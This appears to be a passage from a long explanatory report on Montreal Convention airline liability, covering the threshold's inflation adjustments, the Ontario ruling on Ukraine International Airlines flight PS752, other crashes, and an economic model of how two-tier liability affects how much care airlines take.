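Old figures still appear in many places. AHBL's page on the 2014 review still gives 113,100 SDR as the present level. Slides from ICAO's *International Air Law Treaty Workshop* (2026), held in Dar es Salaam that February, give US$160,000 for death or injury, US$1,600 for baggage and US$27 a kilogram for cargo. All three match the 2009 amounts converted at about US$1.41 per SDR, so the slides seem to reuse a conversion that was two revisions out of date.

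Governments can also be slow to update their own law. New Zealand changed its statute on the day the 2024 figures took effect, but Australia's minister declared them more than ten months later, in Commonwealth of Australia's *Notice under Section 9K(1)(b) of Civil Aviation (Carriers' Liability) Act 1959* (2025). The British order certifying the 2019 figures, UK Government's *Carriage by Air (Revision of Limits of Liability under the Montreal Convention)* (2021), came into force almost two years after the increase. The delays matter less than they might because, according to Clyde & Co, the new sums override anything lower in an airline's contract. In U.S. Department of Transportation's *Inflation Adjustments to Liability Limits Governed by the Montreal Convention* (2020), officials warned airlines and ticket agents that they would treat a failure to update notices promptly as an unfair or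 deceptive practice.

### Has the threshold kept its value?

The threshold has risen by 52 per cent since 2003, which keeps pace with prices as measured by the Convention's inflation factors. But the adjustments cover inflation only from November 2003, when the Convention came into force, four and a half years after the delegates agreed on the figure. American prices rose by about 10 per cent between 1999 and 2003, and no review has made up for that rise. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Inflation Adjustments to Liability Limits Governed by the Montreal Convention* (2009) shows that the first increase covered only 2003 to 2008.

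Claimants also spend their compensation in their own currency, and Article 24 does not correct for exchange rates. In October 2009 an SDR was worth US$1.58, so the new threshold of 113,100 SDR came to about US$178,700. Fifteen years later an SDR was worth US$1.33, and the threshold of 151,880 SDR came to about US$202,500. The threshold had risen by 34 per cent in SDRs but by only 13 per cent in dollars, while American prices rose by 46 per cent. In Japan the threshold rose faster than prices. The yen fell from about 91 to the dollar to about 150, so the threshold went from some 16 million yen to 30 million, while prices rose by less than a fifth.

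The 100,000 SDR figure lost much more of its value before 1999. An SDR was worth about US$1.20 in 1975, so the cap that delegates wrote into Additional Protocol No. 3 came to about US$120,000. By the CPI-U, that was equivalent to about US$370,000 in 1999. The 100,000 SDR that the Montreal conference adopted was worth about US$135,000, a little over a third of that. Matching the 1975 value would have required a threshold of roughly 275,000 SDR. A price index for all the currencies in the SDR would give a somewhat different answer, since German and Japanese prices rose less than American ones and British and Italian prices rose more, but the erosion would still be severe.

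The Warsaw cap is harder to compare with the threshold because it was set as a quantity of gold. A Warsaw franc was 65.5 milligrams of gold, nine-tenths pure. Article 23 of the Montreal Convention still describes this unit, for states outside the International Monetary Fund whose law does not allow conversion from SDRs. The cap of 125,000 francs was about 237 troy ounces of pure gold. When the Warsaw Convention took effect in February 1933, the official American price of US$20.67 an ounce made the cap worth about US$4,900. In January 1934 the United States raised the price to US$35, and the same gold became worth about US$8,300, the figure that histories usually quote.

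The next table converts the main sums into the dollars of 2024, using annual averages of the CPI-U.

| Date | Sum per passenger | Value then (US$) | Value in 2024 prices (US$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1933 | 125,000 francs, a cap | 4,900 | 118,000 |
| 1934 | 125,000 francs, a cap | 8,300 | 194,000 |
| 1955 | 250,000 francs, a cap | 16,600 | 194,000 |
| 1966 | US$75,000, a cap | 75,000 | 726,000 |
| 1975 | 100,000 SDR, a cap (never in force) | 120,000 | 700,000 |
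| 2000 | 100,000 SDR, the threshold | 135,000 | 246,000 |
| October 2009 | 113,100 SDR, the threshold | 178,700 | 261,000 |
| October 2024 | 151,880 SDR, the threshold | 202,500 | 202,500 |

The threshold up to which an airline is now liable without regard to fault is worth about as much as the Warsaw cap was in 1934. The Hague Protocol doubled the nominal cap in 1955, but this only restored it to its 1934 value. The 1966 agreement, by contrast, promised passengers on American routes strict liability up to a limit that, after inflation, was worth more than three times today's threshold.

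Gold would have kept its value better than any of the treaty limits. At the October 2024 price of about US$2,700 an ounce, the 237 ounces of the Warsaw cap were worth about US$640,000. The drafters' choice of gold in 1929 was therefore defensible, although its price moves too erratically to measure what families lose.

Earnings are a better measure than prices, because most of the financial loss from a death is lost earnings, and earnings have risen much faster than prices since the 1930s. In 1934 the Warsaw cap equalled about sixteen years of American national output per person. The threshold equalled just under four years in 2000 and less than two and a half in 2024. Article 24 adjusts the threshold for prices but not for earnings growth, so the share of a typical death claim that the lower tier covers will keep shrinking in any country where real wages are rising.

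Because the threshold is not a cap, a fall in its real value hurts only passengers with large losses whose airline succeeds in its defence, and an increase helps the same people. The Australian lawyer Peter Carter told the NZ Herald that the 2024 revision would benefit passengers in cases where the airline was not at fault.

### How the threshold compares with what families lose

Airlines settle most death claims privately, so nobody can say with confidence what a typical payment is. But courts and public funds use published rules, which show roughly where the threshold falls.

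After the 2001 attacks, the US government's September 11th Victim Compensation Fund estimated each family's loss without a trial. It paid an average of about US$2.1 million for a death after deducting life insurance and similar benefits. Its smallest award for a death was US$250,000, which is more than the threshold is worth even now. The fund may not show what courts would have awarded, because families who accepted an award gave up the right to sue the airlines and Congress had political reasons to be generous. American juries can award far more. In November 2025 a federal jury in Chicago set damages of more than US$28 million for one passenger on the Ethiopian Airlines flight that crashed in 2019. The defendant was Boeing, which had accepted responsibility, rather than the airline.

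India's Supreme Court set out a standard method for calculating compensation for road deaths in judgments of 2009 and 2017. For a self-employed man of 34 who earned 20,000 rupees a month and supported a wife, two children and his mother, the court adds 40 per cent for the rise in earnings he could have expected, subtracts a quarter for his own living costs, and multiplies the annual result by 16, a number fixed by his age. His family receives about 4 million rupees (US$48,000 at the October 2024 exchange rate), which is less than a quarter of the threshold, plus small fixed sums for bereavement and the funeral. He would have had to earn about 84,000 rupees (US$1,000) a month for his family's claim to reach the threshold.

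For an American who earned US$60,000 a year, the same formula gives about US$1 million, five times the threshold. American courts do not use this formula, and many would add money for the loss of the person's companionship, but the comparison shows how much of the gap comes from income alone.

National income is only a rough guide, however. Indian courts have awarded large sums when the victim earned a large salary. In 2020 the Supreme Court awarded about 76 million rupees, then roughly US$1 million, to the family of a company's regional director who died when an Air India Express flight from Dubai crashed at Mangalore in 2010. In England, by contrast, the death of a child produces a small claim because the parents have usually lost no financial support. They can recover funeral costs and a fixed sum for bereavement, which is £15,120 for a death in 2024, and the whole claim falls in the lower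 tier.

Serious injuries can cost more than deaths, since a paralysed passenger may need paid care for decades. The million-SDR spinal injury is realistic in a rich country. Damages for a broken wrist or a burn from spilt coffee will fall below the threshold almost anywhere.

For many passengers from poorer countries, then, the Convention amounts to strict liability for the whole loss, and the airline gains nothing by proving that it was careful. The upper tier matters mainly for well-paid passengers, people with lasting disabilities, and anyone who can sue where damages are high. Article 33 allows a claimant to sue where the airline is based, where it has the office that sold the ticket, or at the journey's destination. For death or injury, the claimant may also sue in the country where the passenger had their main and permanent home, if the airline flies there and does business from premises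 there. Where a passenger lived can therefore determine whether a claim exceeds the threshold.

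## What must an airline prove to limit its liability, and is following safety rules enough?

The Montreal Convention does not define negligence, so national courts decide what an airline must prove to keep its liability at the threshold. Ontario's courts have given the fullest answer so far, in a case about an airliner that Iranian missiles shot down in 2020. They held that the airline's compliance with its own manuals and its country's law was not enough to prove that it had not been negligent.

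### From "all necessary measures" to "not negligent"

Taken literally, Warsaw's "all necessary measures" test was almost impossible to pass, because an airline that had taken every measure necessary to prevent an accident would not have had one. A federal court in New York made this point in the cargo case *Manufacturers Hanover Trust v. Alitalia* (1977) and read "necessary" to mean "reasonable".

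On that reading an airline could win. In *Chisholm v. British European Airways* (1963), a passenger left her seat after the crew had told everyone to fasten their belts, and was hurt when the aircraft hit turbulence. An English court held that the airline had done enough by giving the warning. Airlines still have one of their better chances of winning in turbulence cases, because weather radar cannot detect turbulence in clear air. If the *Evans* claim against Air Canada came to trial, the airline would want to show that its pilots had received no warning from forecasts or other crews, and that they had the seat-belt sign on as soon as they had reason for concern.

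An airline that could not explain an accident was worse off. Pan American's flying boat *Hawaii Clipper* vanished between Guam and Manila in 1938, leaving no wreckage from which to work out what the crew had done. In 1943 a New York court awarded a passenger's family only the Warsaw cap, about US$8,300, because they could not prove wilful misconduct.

The 1999 delegates kept a version of the old test for delay. Under Article 19, an airline is not liable for a late flight if it took "all measures that could reasonably be required". For death and injury they replaced the old test with the negligence test, which probably leads to the same result in most cases, since courts had already read "necessary" as "reasonable". The lower tier makes more difference, because the passenger in *Chisholm* would now have a claim up to the threshold, although the airline could argue under Article 20 that she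 had caused her own injury.

In the lower tier, an airline cannot avoid liability by proving that it took care. In a 2022 case at the Court of Justice of the European Union, for example, a passenger had fallen on Austrian Airlines' boarding stairs for no reason anyone could establish. The court ruled that the fall counted as an accident even if the airline had met all its safety duties.

Above the threshold, courts apply their own country's law of negligence, as Justice Jasmine Akbarali explained in the Ontario Superior Court of Justice's *S. v. Ukraine International Airlines JSC* (2024). Article 21(2)(a) protects the airline if the damage was "not due to" its negligence. The airline can show that it took reasonable care, or that its carelessness made no difference to what happened. It must prove that its account is more likely than not.

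### The shooting-down of flight PS752

Early on 8 January 2020, Iran fired ballistic missiles at two bases in Iraq where American soldiers were stationed, in retaliation for the American airstrike that had killed General Qasem Soleimani five days earlier. President Trump had threatened to strike 52 Iranian sites if Iran retaliated, and Iran's air defences were on high alert.

Ukraine International Airlines (UIA) flight PS752, a Boeing 737 bound for Kyiv, took off from Tehran's main airport at 6:12 a.m., nearly an hour late. Minutes later, a unit of Iran's Revolutionary Guard hit it with two surface-to-air missiles, killing all 167 passengers and nine crew.

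Iran denied responsibility for three days. It then said that the unit's radar had been misaligned by 105 degrees after a move of about 100 metres, so that an aircraft climbing away from Tehran looked like a missile approaching the city. The judge found this implausible. The launcher was designed to move often, its crew could have identified the aircraft through a camera, and other airliners had flown a similar path that night without harm. Nobody outside Iran knows why the unit fired, but the families could claim against the airline without knowing.

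Relatives brought a class action and 101 individual claims in Ontario. UIA accepted that the shooting was an accident under the Convention and that the airline was strictly liable up to the threshold of 128,821 SDR (about C$230,000) per passenger. The only question at trial was whether UIA could prove that it had not been negligent in letting the aircraft leave. The parties agreed that the answer would bind every Montreal Convention claim in the Ontario court. The ruling did not affect a few passengers' claims that still fell under the Warsaw Convention.

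The trial took 18 days between November 2023 and January 2024. Most of the evidence about the airline's decision came from Petro Martynenko, UIA's director of aviation security.

Martynenko began assessing the risk to the flight from home at about 4 a.m. Tehran time, after learning of the missile launches. It was the night after Orthodox Christmas, and he worked alone because he did not want to disturb colleagues who had spent the holiday with their families. He relied mostly on Russian- and Ukrainian-language news, and he rated the risk higher than he had two days before, but still acceptable.

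At 3:37 a.m. the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had barred American aircraft from Iranian airspace, citing the danger of "miscalculation or mis-identification". At about 4:15 a.m. Osprey Flight Solutions, which sells risk advice to airlines, publicly rated the danger there as extreme and advised operators to defer all flights unless they had made their own specific assessment. Martynenko checked neither source, although his department had consulted Osprey's public alerts a few days earlier. He also did not contact the pilot, the airline's operations centre, Ukraine's aviation regulator or any other airline.

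### Why approved procedures did not clear the airline

UIA's paperwork was in order. Ukraine's regulator had approved its security and safety programmes, and Martynenko held a current certificate for assessing threats. The airline had also passed IATA's operational safety audit, which many airlines rely on when choosing partners.

The judge weighed this evidence under a rule from *Ryan v. Victoria* (1999). In that case, a motorcyclist's wheel caught in the gap beside a railway track in a city street. The gap was within the width that regulations allowed, but the Supreme Court of Canada still held the railway companies negligent. The court said that complying with a statute is evidence of reasonable care but does not replace the duty to take such care. Compliance counts for more where the law spells out exactly what to do, and for less where the law is general, lets the company choose how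 to comply, or does not clearly cover the situation.

UIA's manuals and Ukrainian law were general in this sense. The security manual explained how to assess threats but gave no method for judging the threat from surface-to-air missiles. The safety manuals gave no specific process for flights in airspace affected by armed conflict. The judge concluded that following the manuals and the law could not be enough on a morning when one country had just fired missiles at another's troops and expected a reply.

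| What UIA relied on | Why it did not clear the airline |
|---|---|
| Manuals that Ukraine's regulator had approved | They offered no specific method for missile threats or conflict zones |
| A valid IATA audit certificate | The audit's own standards required an analysis of hazards from armed conflict, which UIA did not carry out |
| Iran had kept its airspace open and issued no warning | Iran had just fired missiles through that airspace without warning anyone |
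| Other airlines were flying | UIA had no evidence that they had assessed the risk |

UIA had also broken some of its own rules, so PS752 does not clearly show how a court would treat an airline that had followed all of them. UIA's operations manual assigned a safety group to assess hazards from armed conflict, but nobody told the group about the missiles. A memorandum issued by Martynenko in July 2019 classed the Tehran route as high-risk and required security staff to tell crews about military activity in the region. He testified that there had been no such activity, because Iran's missile launches did not count and only an American response would have. The judge called this "a poor effort at rationalizing".

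A fully compliant airline would have had a better case, but the judge's reasoning about general rules, which she stated as a separate ground, would still apply to it.

### Voluntary guidance as the measure of care

In place of the manuals, the judge measured UIA's conduct mainly against an ICAO publication, Doc 10084, *Risk Assessment Manual for Civil Aircraft Operations Over or Near Conflict Zones*. ICAO wrote it after a missile destroyed Malaysia Airlines flight MH17 over eastern Ukraine in 2014 and Dutch investigators criticised how airlines judged such risks. It contains advice to states and airlines and is not law. UIA accepted that it was relevant, and Martynenko said he had considered it, so the judge did not have to decide whether a directive from Ukraine's regulator had made it compulsory.

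Under Doc 10084, an airline should make its own decision even when the country below has not restricted its airspace. It should draw on official notices, information from states and other operators, and open sources such as news and social media, and it should check them against each other. The manual lists the factors that most increase the danger of a mistaken attack:

- military aircraft in combat or on hostile reconnaissance;
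- aircraft carrying troops or military equipment;
- poorly trained missile crews, or weak control over who may fire;
- ineffective air traffic management;
- a route close to places of high strategic importance.

The judge found no evidence that Martynenko had considered any of them. PS752's route passed near the Alghadir missile base, about 30 miles west of Tehran. Press reports of a 2011 explosion there had made its location public, and Martynenko admitted that knowing about it would have affected his assessment. He had assumed that Iran would never approve a route close to a military site.

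Doc 10084 also separates security assessments, which deal with deliberate attacks, from safety assessments, which deal with accidents, including the chance that a nervous missile crew mistakes an airliner for a bomber. UIA assessed only security. Its vice president of flight operations testified that the airline would assess the safety risk of a conflict zone only after some official recognition of armed conflict. The judge replied that passengers flying among missiles do not care whether anyone has declared a conflict zone.

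The missing assessment mattered because the manual's sample method, which combines probability with severity, would probably have rated the risk intolerable. An event that is "unlikely to occur but possible" scores 3, and one that destroys an aircraft and kills many people scores A. The sample table classes 3A as intolerable, so the airline must act at once to reduce the risk or stop flying. The next probability score down is for events not known to have happened, and after MH17 an airline could hardly have given that score to a mistaken shootdown. The table is only an example, and each airline sets its own tolerances. Jonathan Gillespie, an aviation safety expert who testified for the families, accepted that UIA could in theory have rated the risk "tolerable". Even then, he said, it would have had to take precautions, which in this case meant delaying the flight.

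UIA's expert on these questions was Edmond Soliday, a former head of safety at United Airlines. The judge refused to accept him as an expert because his knowledge was out of date. He had left United shortly after the September 2001 attacks, had never used Doc 10084, and did not recognise the code that marks an FAA notice about a conflict zone. The burden of proof ordinarily falls on the claimant, but here it fell on the airline, which was left without a qualified witness to contradict the families' experts on how an airline should assess the risk.

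### Other airlines were still flying

Eight airliners left Tehran between the start of Iran's missile attack and the departure of PS752. Six of them took off after the FAA's notice, including Austrian Airlines, Turkish Airlines and Qatar Airways flights. These departures were probably UIA's best evidence. If negligence means falling below the standard of a reasonable airline, what other airlines actually did that night should matter.

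The courts gave little weight to the fact that other airlines were still flying. Martynenko told the trial that he had assumed those airlines had assessed the risk properly, though he had not asked them. His proof was that their flights appeared on a flight-tracking website. KLM had decided an hour and a half before the missiles hit to avoid Iran and Iraq, and Air Canada was also diverting its flights. Arrivals were weaker evidence than departures, since a crew already in the air might have had too little fuel to go elsewhere or no safer airport within reach.

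This is a heavy demand on an airline, because its competitors hold the records that would show whether their decisions were sound, and they have no reason to hand over documents that might embarrass them. UIA called no evidence from any of the six. In another case, competitors' decisions to fly might support a defence if the airline could also show why they thought it was safe.

American courts have taken a similar view of common practice since *The T.J. Hooper* (1932). Two tugs lost their barges in a storm that their crews would have known about with working radios. Few tug owners supplied radios at the time, but the appeals court held the owner liable because a whole industry can be slow to adopt an obvious precaution.

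### Proving that it would have made no difference

UIA also argued that a proper assessment would have led to a decision to fly. It cited a Dutch Safety Board report on how airlines behaved around the shooting. Between the missile attack and the loss of PS752, 31 flights by EU airlines from eight countries crossed Iran or Iraq. The board thought the standard method of assessing risk gave too much weight to how unlikely an attack was and too little to its consequences. UIA argued that a careful airline using that method would have reached the same conclusion as Martynenko.

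The judge answered that the board had mainly criticised airlines for flying before 8 January, and that air traffic clearly dropped after the missile attack. She accepted the evidence of John Edwards, a security expert for the families, who assessed the risk himself using only information available that night. He found that the only way to reduce the risk was to cancel the flight. Edwards said that even under Martynenko's own revised rating of "medium", the airline should at least have delayed it.

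The burden of proof had its clearest effect on the smaller question of whether the pilot, who died, would have refused to leave if Martynenko had told him about the missiles. The judge accepted that this was "perhaps, unknowable". That uncertainty would count against the families in an ordinary negligence claim, but under Article 21(2) it counted against UIA, which had offered no evidence that the pilot would have taken off regardless.

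The airline also argued that the loss was too remote, meaning too far-fetched a result of its decision for the law to hold it responsible. That argument failed too, because Osprey and the FAA had both warned of this kind of mistake, and one passenger had texted her brother about the same fear.

### What the appeal decided

Three judges of the Court of Appeal for Ontario unanimously dismissed UIA's appeal in *N.S. v. Ukraine International Airlines PJSC* (2025) on 11 August 2025. They also left in place an order that the airline pay the families' legal costs of C$4,964,580.72. UIA had complained that the many teams of lawyers duplicated each other's work.

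UIA disputed only how the trial judge had applied negligence law, not her statement of it, so the appeal court mostly looked for an obvious and decisive error in her findings, and found none. It rejected the argument that Doc 10084 covered only aircraft at cruising altitude, pointing to the words "over or near" in the document's title. UIA also claimed a right to decide to fly regardless of what the assessment showed. The court did not decide whether this right exists, because using it that morning would have been unreasonable.

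UIA asked the court to read the guidance in Doc 10084 differently from Gillespie and Edwards, and the judges declined because UIA had called no qualified witness to support its reading. However, they said that this was the first case of its kind, in Canada or elsewhere, and that they were not endorsing the two experts' approach as "conclusively correct". Future courts would need to test the method with experts on both sides. The court also said that airlines need not always consult FAA notices and Osprey's alerts. Martynenko was negligent because he gathered too little information when better sources were free and readily available.

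Under these rulings, an airline that ignores the most relevant guidance will struggle to disprove negligence, at least in Ontario. But neither court had to decide whether an airline that followed Doc 10084 step by step and still chose to fly would have met the standard.

*Ontario Court of Appeal upholds unlimited liability in 2020 Ukraine International Airlines* (Schofield, 2025) quotes Roderick Winsor, a lawyer for some of the families, as saying that airlines could no longer "tick boxes and wait for others to stop them". *Airline Held Liable In Landmark Case Involving Conflict Zone* (Howie, Sacks & Henry, 2024), an account by a law firm that acted for the families, includes an interview in which Osprey's chief executive made a similar point. He said that government information about airspace is often late, secret or shaped by politics. He has a commercial interest in saying so, because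 his company sells an alternative, but Iran gave no warning that night, which supports his point.

In August 2025 UIA could still ask the Supreme Court of Canada to hear a further appeal, and the courts had not yet assessed each family's losses. Schofield reported that the airline faced unlimited liability for all 176 deaths, but Article 17 covers only passengers, so the families of the nine crew members have to rely on other law.

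### When someone else fired the missile

Article 21(2)(b) lets an airline limit its liability if the damage was due solely to the fault of a third party. Because of the word "solely", this defence failed for PS752 even though Iran fired the missiles. The Ontario Superior Court of Justice followed *Nelson v. Lorenzo*, a 2021 Connecticut ruling, and held that courts do not divide fault between an airline and a third party under this article. An airline that is even 1 per cent responsible cannot limit its liability to the threshold, so it owes a passenger with a proven loss of 1,000,000 SDR the full amount, not 10,000 SDR.

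The families' experience with Iran shows why the rule matters, even though it looks harsh when the main wrongdoer is a state. In 2021 some of them won a default judgment of C$107 million against Iran, which had not defended the claim. They then tried to collect from Iranian property and bank accounts in Canada, but the courts held that diplomatic immunity protected these assets, and the Supreme Court of Canada refused to hear an appeal, according to CTV News' *Supreme Court won't hear bid by families of victims to enforce ruling*. If liability had been divided by share of blame, the families would have had to collect most of their compensation from a defendant that does not pay. UIA may still try to recover its own payments from Iran, but it would probably meet the same obstacle.

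The defence can work where the airline had no part in the cause, for example if a manufacturer hid a defect that no inspection could reveal.

### American courts and the federal rules

American law is similar to Canadian law on this point. Congress told the FAA to set "minimum standards" for safety, and provided that remedies under the federal aviation statute are in addition to any others the law allows. Courts have generally inferred from this that an airline can meet every FAA regulation and still be negligent. Under the general American rule, stated in the American Law Institute's *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, obeying a regulation does not rule out negligence if a reasonable person would have taken further precautions.

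Another turbulence case complicated this. Passengers on a 1991 American Airlines flight from New York to San Juan said that the crew had failed to avoid rough air or warn them of it, and a jury awarded them more than US$2 million. In *Abdullah v. American Airlines* (1999), a federal appeals court held that federal standards of aviation safety displace state ones. Juries therefore cannot invent a stricter duty, but the federal standards include a rule that nobody may operate an aircraft in a "careless or reckless manner" that endangers others. Where no specific regulation covers the facts, the jury applies that general rule, a test close to negligence, so an airline cannot win just by showing that it met the specific rules. Other American appeals courts have been less willing to displace state law, so the law varies across the country.

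Breaking a safety rule hurts an airline in court much more than following one helps it. The bomb that destroyed Pan Am flight 103 over Lockerbie in 1988 was in an unaccompanied suitcase. FAA rules required the airline to match such bags to passengers or search them by hand, but Pan Am had only X-rayed them. It claimed that an FAA official had given permission. Terrorists had planted the bomb and the claimants had the burden of proof, but in 1992 a New York jury still found wilful misconduct, which removed the Warsaw Convention's cap on Pan Am's liability.

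### Why so few cases reach trial

In Law Times' *Court finds liability not limited under international aviation convention in Ukraine Airlines*, Joe Fiorante, who represented one of the PS752 families, said that most aviation cases settle. In the rest, he said, courts usually give only a few preliminary rulings on points of law. The High Court of Australia's judgment in *Evans* was one such ruling. Fiorante called PS752 one of the first fully contested negligence trials under the Convention.

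The defence can reduce what passengers receive even when the case settles before trial. Suppose a passenger has a provable loss of 1,000,000 SDR, and both sides think the airline has a one-in-four chance of proving that it was careful. At today's threshold the claim is worth 151,880 SDR plus three-quarters of the remaining 848,120, or 787,970 SDR. A settlement near that figure suits both sides. The airline pays about 212,000 SDR less than the full loss and avoids a trial that could cost more than that.

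The defence is worth more to an airline after a disaster, because one finding can settle every claim. With a hundred such passengers, the same one-in-four chance is worth about 21 million SDR. The costs order against UIA was roughly 2.5 million SDR. This difference may explain why the fullest test of the defence came from a crash that killed 167 passengers rather than from a claim for a back injury.

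Published rulings are a poor guide to how often airlines would succeed in limiting their liability, because disputes can end without a judgment. An airline with a hopeless defence will usually concede the upper tier, and one with a strong defence can settle for little more than the threshold.

### Germanwings, MH370, MH17 and Air India

Germanwings had no argument for limiting its liability after the crash of March 2015. Its co-pilot had locked the captain out of the cockpit and flown 150 people, himself included, into a mountain in the French Alps. Because he was the airline's employee, his act counted against it. Insurers set aside about US$300 million for the costs of the crash. Relatives who wanted more compensation for their grief and suffering sued the parent company, Lufthansa, and a flight school it owned, arguing that the companies should have kept the co-pilot from flying. In 2021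 a German appeals court dismissed those claims because it held that checking pilots' medical fitness was the state's task.

Malaysia Airlines flight MH370 disappeared in March 2014 with 239 people on board. Malaysian investigators reported in 2018 that they could not determine the cause, so the airline is in the same position as Pan American after 1938, except that liability now has no cap. Many families settled. In December 2025, according to press reports, a court in Beijing ordered the airline to pay about 2.9 million yuan (US$410,000) to each of eight families. That is more than twice the threshold for the flight, so the defence evidently did not limit the awards.

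The loss of MH17 four months later could have been a far better test than PS752 of whether following safety rules is enough. Ukraine had closed the airspace over the fighting up to 32,000 feet, and the aircraft was flying at 33,000. According to the Dutch Safety Board, 160 airliners crossed the area that day before Ukraine closed it completely. Malaysia Airlines could have argued that it obeyed the restriction, that it did what nearly everyone else was doing, and that Doc 10084 did not yet exist. But fighters on the ground had already shot down military aircraft, and some airlines were avoiding the region. The airline reached confidential settlements with most of the families by the summer of 2016, so no court decided which argument was stronger.

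Air India flight 171 crashed seconds after leaving Ahmedabad for London in June 2025, killing 241 of the 242 people on board and 19 on the ground. India's investigators reported a month later that both engines' fuel switches had moved to cut-off just after take-off. On the cockpit recording, one pilot asked the other why he had cut off the fuel, and the other said he had not. The investigators' preliminary report did not explain how the switches moved. If a pilot moved them, deliberately or by mistake, Air India will find it very hard to avoid liability above the threshold. If a defect moved them, the airline could try to prove that the fault was entirely the manufacturer's. If nobody can establish the cause, the airline will owe the passengers' families their full losses.

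## Does a two-tier rule make a company take more care?

The Ontario courts decided who should pay after an aircraft had been lost, while economists who study accident law mostly ask how the prospect of paying changes what a company does before an accident. They have worked out the effects of strict liability and negligence in detail, and the effect of a rule that combines the two follows from those results.

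### The basic model

Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School, developed much of the theory. His *Liability for Accidents* (2005) models a company that spends *x* on care and has a probability *p*(*x*) of causing an accident with harm *D*. Each extra dollar of care lowers that probability, but by less than the one before. The expected cost to society is *x* + *p*(*x*)*D*, the spending on care plus the harm multiplied by its probability. The best level of care minimizes this sum, because beyond that level another dollar of care prevents less than a dollar of expected harm.

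Under strict liability, the company pays *D* after every accident it causes. Its expected cost therefore equals society's, so it chooses the best level of care. Under negligence, it pays *D* only if its care fell short of the legal standard. If courts set the standard at the best level, the company will meet it, because spending slightly less would make it liable for all the harm. The economist John Brown proved both results in 1973. If courts make no mistakes and companies can always pay, the two rules produce the same level of care.

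For harm above the threshold *T*, a company under the Montreal structure owes *T* in any case, and the rest, *D* − *T*, only if its defence fails. If *q*(*x*) is the chance that the defence succeeds after the company has spent *x* on care, the company's expected cost is:

*x* + *p*(*x*)[*T* + (1 − *q*(*x*))(*D* − *T*)]

The rule would amount to strict liability for the whole harm if the defence always failed, and to strict liability capped at *T* if it always succeeded, even for careless companies. Its effect on care therefore depends heavily on how *q* changes as the company spends more.

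### A worked example

Suppose an accident would cause harm of US$1,000 million, and the threshold comes to US$100 million. A crash that killed 500 passengers, each with a provable loss of US$2 million, would produce about these figures, since today's threshold is roughly US$0.2 million per passenger. The company has three choices:

- take no care, which costs nothing and leaves a 10 per cent chance of an accident;
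- meet the legal standard, which costs 20 million and cuts the chance to 5 per cent;
- do more than the standard, which costs 30 million and cuts it to 3.5 per cent.

These risks are many times higher than any real airline's, but they keep the sums simple. The table gives the company's expected cost in millions, including its spending on care.

| Rule | No care | Legal standard | More than the standard | Cheapest for the company |
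|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict liability for all harm | 100 | 70 | 65 | More than the standard |
| Strict liability capped at 100 | 10 | 25 | 33.5 | No care |
| Two tiers, perfect proof | 100 | 25 | 33.5 | Legal standard |
| Two tiers, proof succeeds 0%, 70% and 90% of the time | 100 | 38.5 | 36.65 | More than the standard |
| The same, but the company can pay at most 200 | 20 | 26.5 | 33.85 | No care |

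Under full strict liability, the company bears all the harm. Going beyond the legal standard costs another 10 million and cuts expected harm from 50 million to 35 million, so the company does it. Society faces the same costs, so the legal standard in this example is too low. That can easily happen where a court knows less than the company about how to reduce the risk.

The cap removes almost all of the incentive to take care. A company that takes no care has a 10 per cent chance of paying 100 million, so its expected liability is 10 million. Spending 20 million to halve that risk would save it only 5 million.

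Under a two-tier rule with perfect proof, a careless company always pays the full 1,000 million when harm occurs, so its expected cost is 100 million. A company that meets the standard owes only the threshold, and its total expected cost is 25 million. Spending another 10 million on care would save it just 1.5 million, so it stops at the standard. Nearly all the incentive to take care comes from the upper tier, because the lower tier is only a tenth of the harm.

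When proof is uncertain, the company takes more care than the standard requires. If it only meets the standard, it fails to clear itself three times in ten, so an accident costs it 370 million on average. Taking more care raises its success rate to 90 per cent and lowers that average to 190 million. The extra care costs 10 million and saves 11.85 million in expected liability, of which 5.55 million comes from having fewer accidents and 6.3 million from clearing itself more often when accidents still happen. Neither saving alone would cover the cost, so the company would stay at the standard if extra care did not improve its chances in court. Its success rate has to rise above about 84 per cent for the extra care to be worthwhile.

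The last row, in which the company runs out of money, is explained below.

### Courts' errors

Under ordinary negligence, too, companies tend to exceed the standard when courts may misjudge their care. Shavell explains that this protects them against an unlucky verdict, if the errors are not too widely spread. The extra care can be wasteful. Suppose a company at the legal standard could prove its care only half the time, while one that did more could always prove it. The company would pay up to 44 million for the higher level of care, but society gains only if that level costs less than 35 million.

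Errors that favour careless companies are more dangerous. If a company that took no care could still convince the court that it had been careful slightly more than seven times in ten, taking no care would become its cheapest choice in the fourth row. *Burden of Proof*, an article in the Yale Law Journal, explains that courts can wrongly impose liability or wrongly excuse it, and that a more demanding standard of proof reduces one of these errors but increases the other. Under the Montreal rule, a more demanding standard means that fewer careless airlines avoid paying in full, but more of the careful ones have to.

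### Does it matter who has the burden of proof?

Hay and Spier (1997), in *Burdens of Proof in Civil Litigation*, argue that under certain conditions the burden of proof does not affect how much care a defendant takes. In their model, both sides hold the same conclusive evidence and can present it cheaply, so a defendant loses only if it was careless, whoever has the burden. If the legal standard is worth meeting, the defendant meets it either way. The burden only determines who spends money on evidence, so courts should place it where the expected expense is lower. Hay and Spier do not claim that the burden has no effect on care in practice.

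A passenger and an airline do not hold the same evidence. In the worked example, if ordinary negligence law applied and victims could prove a careless company's fault less than one time in five, a company that took no care would expect to pay under 20 million. That is less than the cost of meeting the standard. Presumed fault raises the expected payment to 100 million if a careless company can never clear itself. *Do presumptions of negligence incentivize optimal precautions?* (Guerra, Luppi and Parisi, 2022) finds more generally that presuming negligence strengthens the incentive to take care where claimants have difficulty proving their case, and that presuming its absence weakens it.

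Gómez (2001), in *Burden of Proof and Strict Liability*, finds that the presumption could discourage care. He changes Hay and Spier's model so that a careless company pays only for the additional harm its carelessness causes. Carelessness then costs less, but a careful company still has to pay to prove its care after every accident that happens despite it. Care is worthwhile only if its cost, plus the expected cost of proving it, is less than the harm it prevents. In the worked example, meeting the standard costs 20 million and prevents 50 million of expected harm. With a 5 per cent chance of an accident, proof would have to cost more than 600 million to put the company off taking care. UIA had to pay the PS752 families about C$5 million in costs.

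Gómez's effect is therefore negligible when the harm is enormous, but it could be serious for a small claim such as a sprained ankle, where a trial about negligence might cost more than the injury. The Montreal rule puts those claims in the lower tier.

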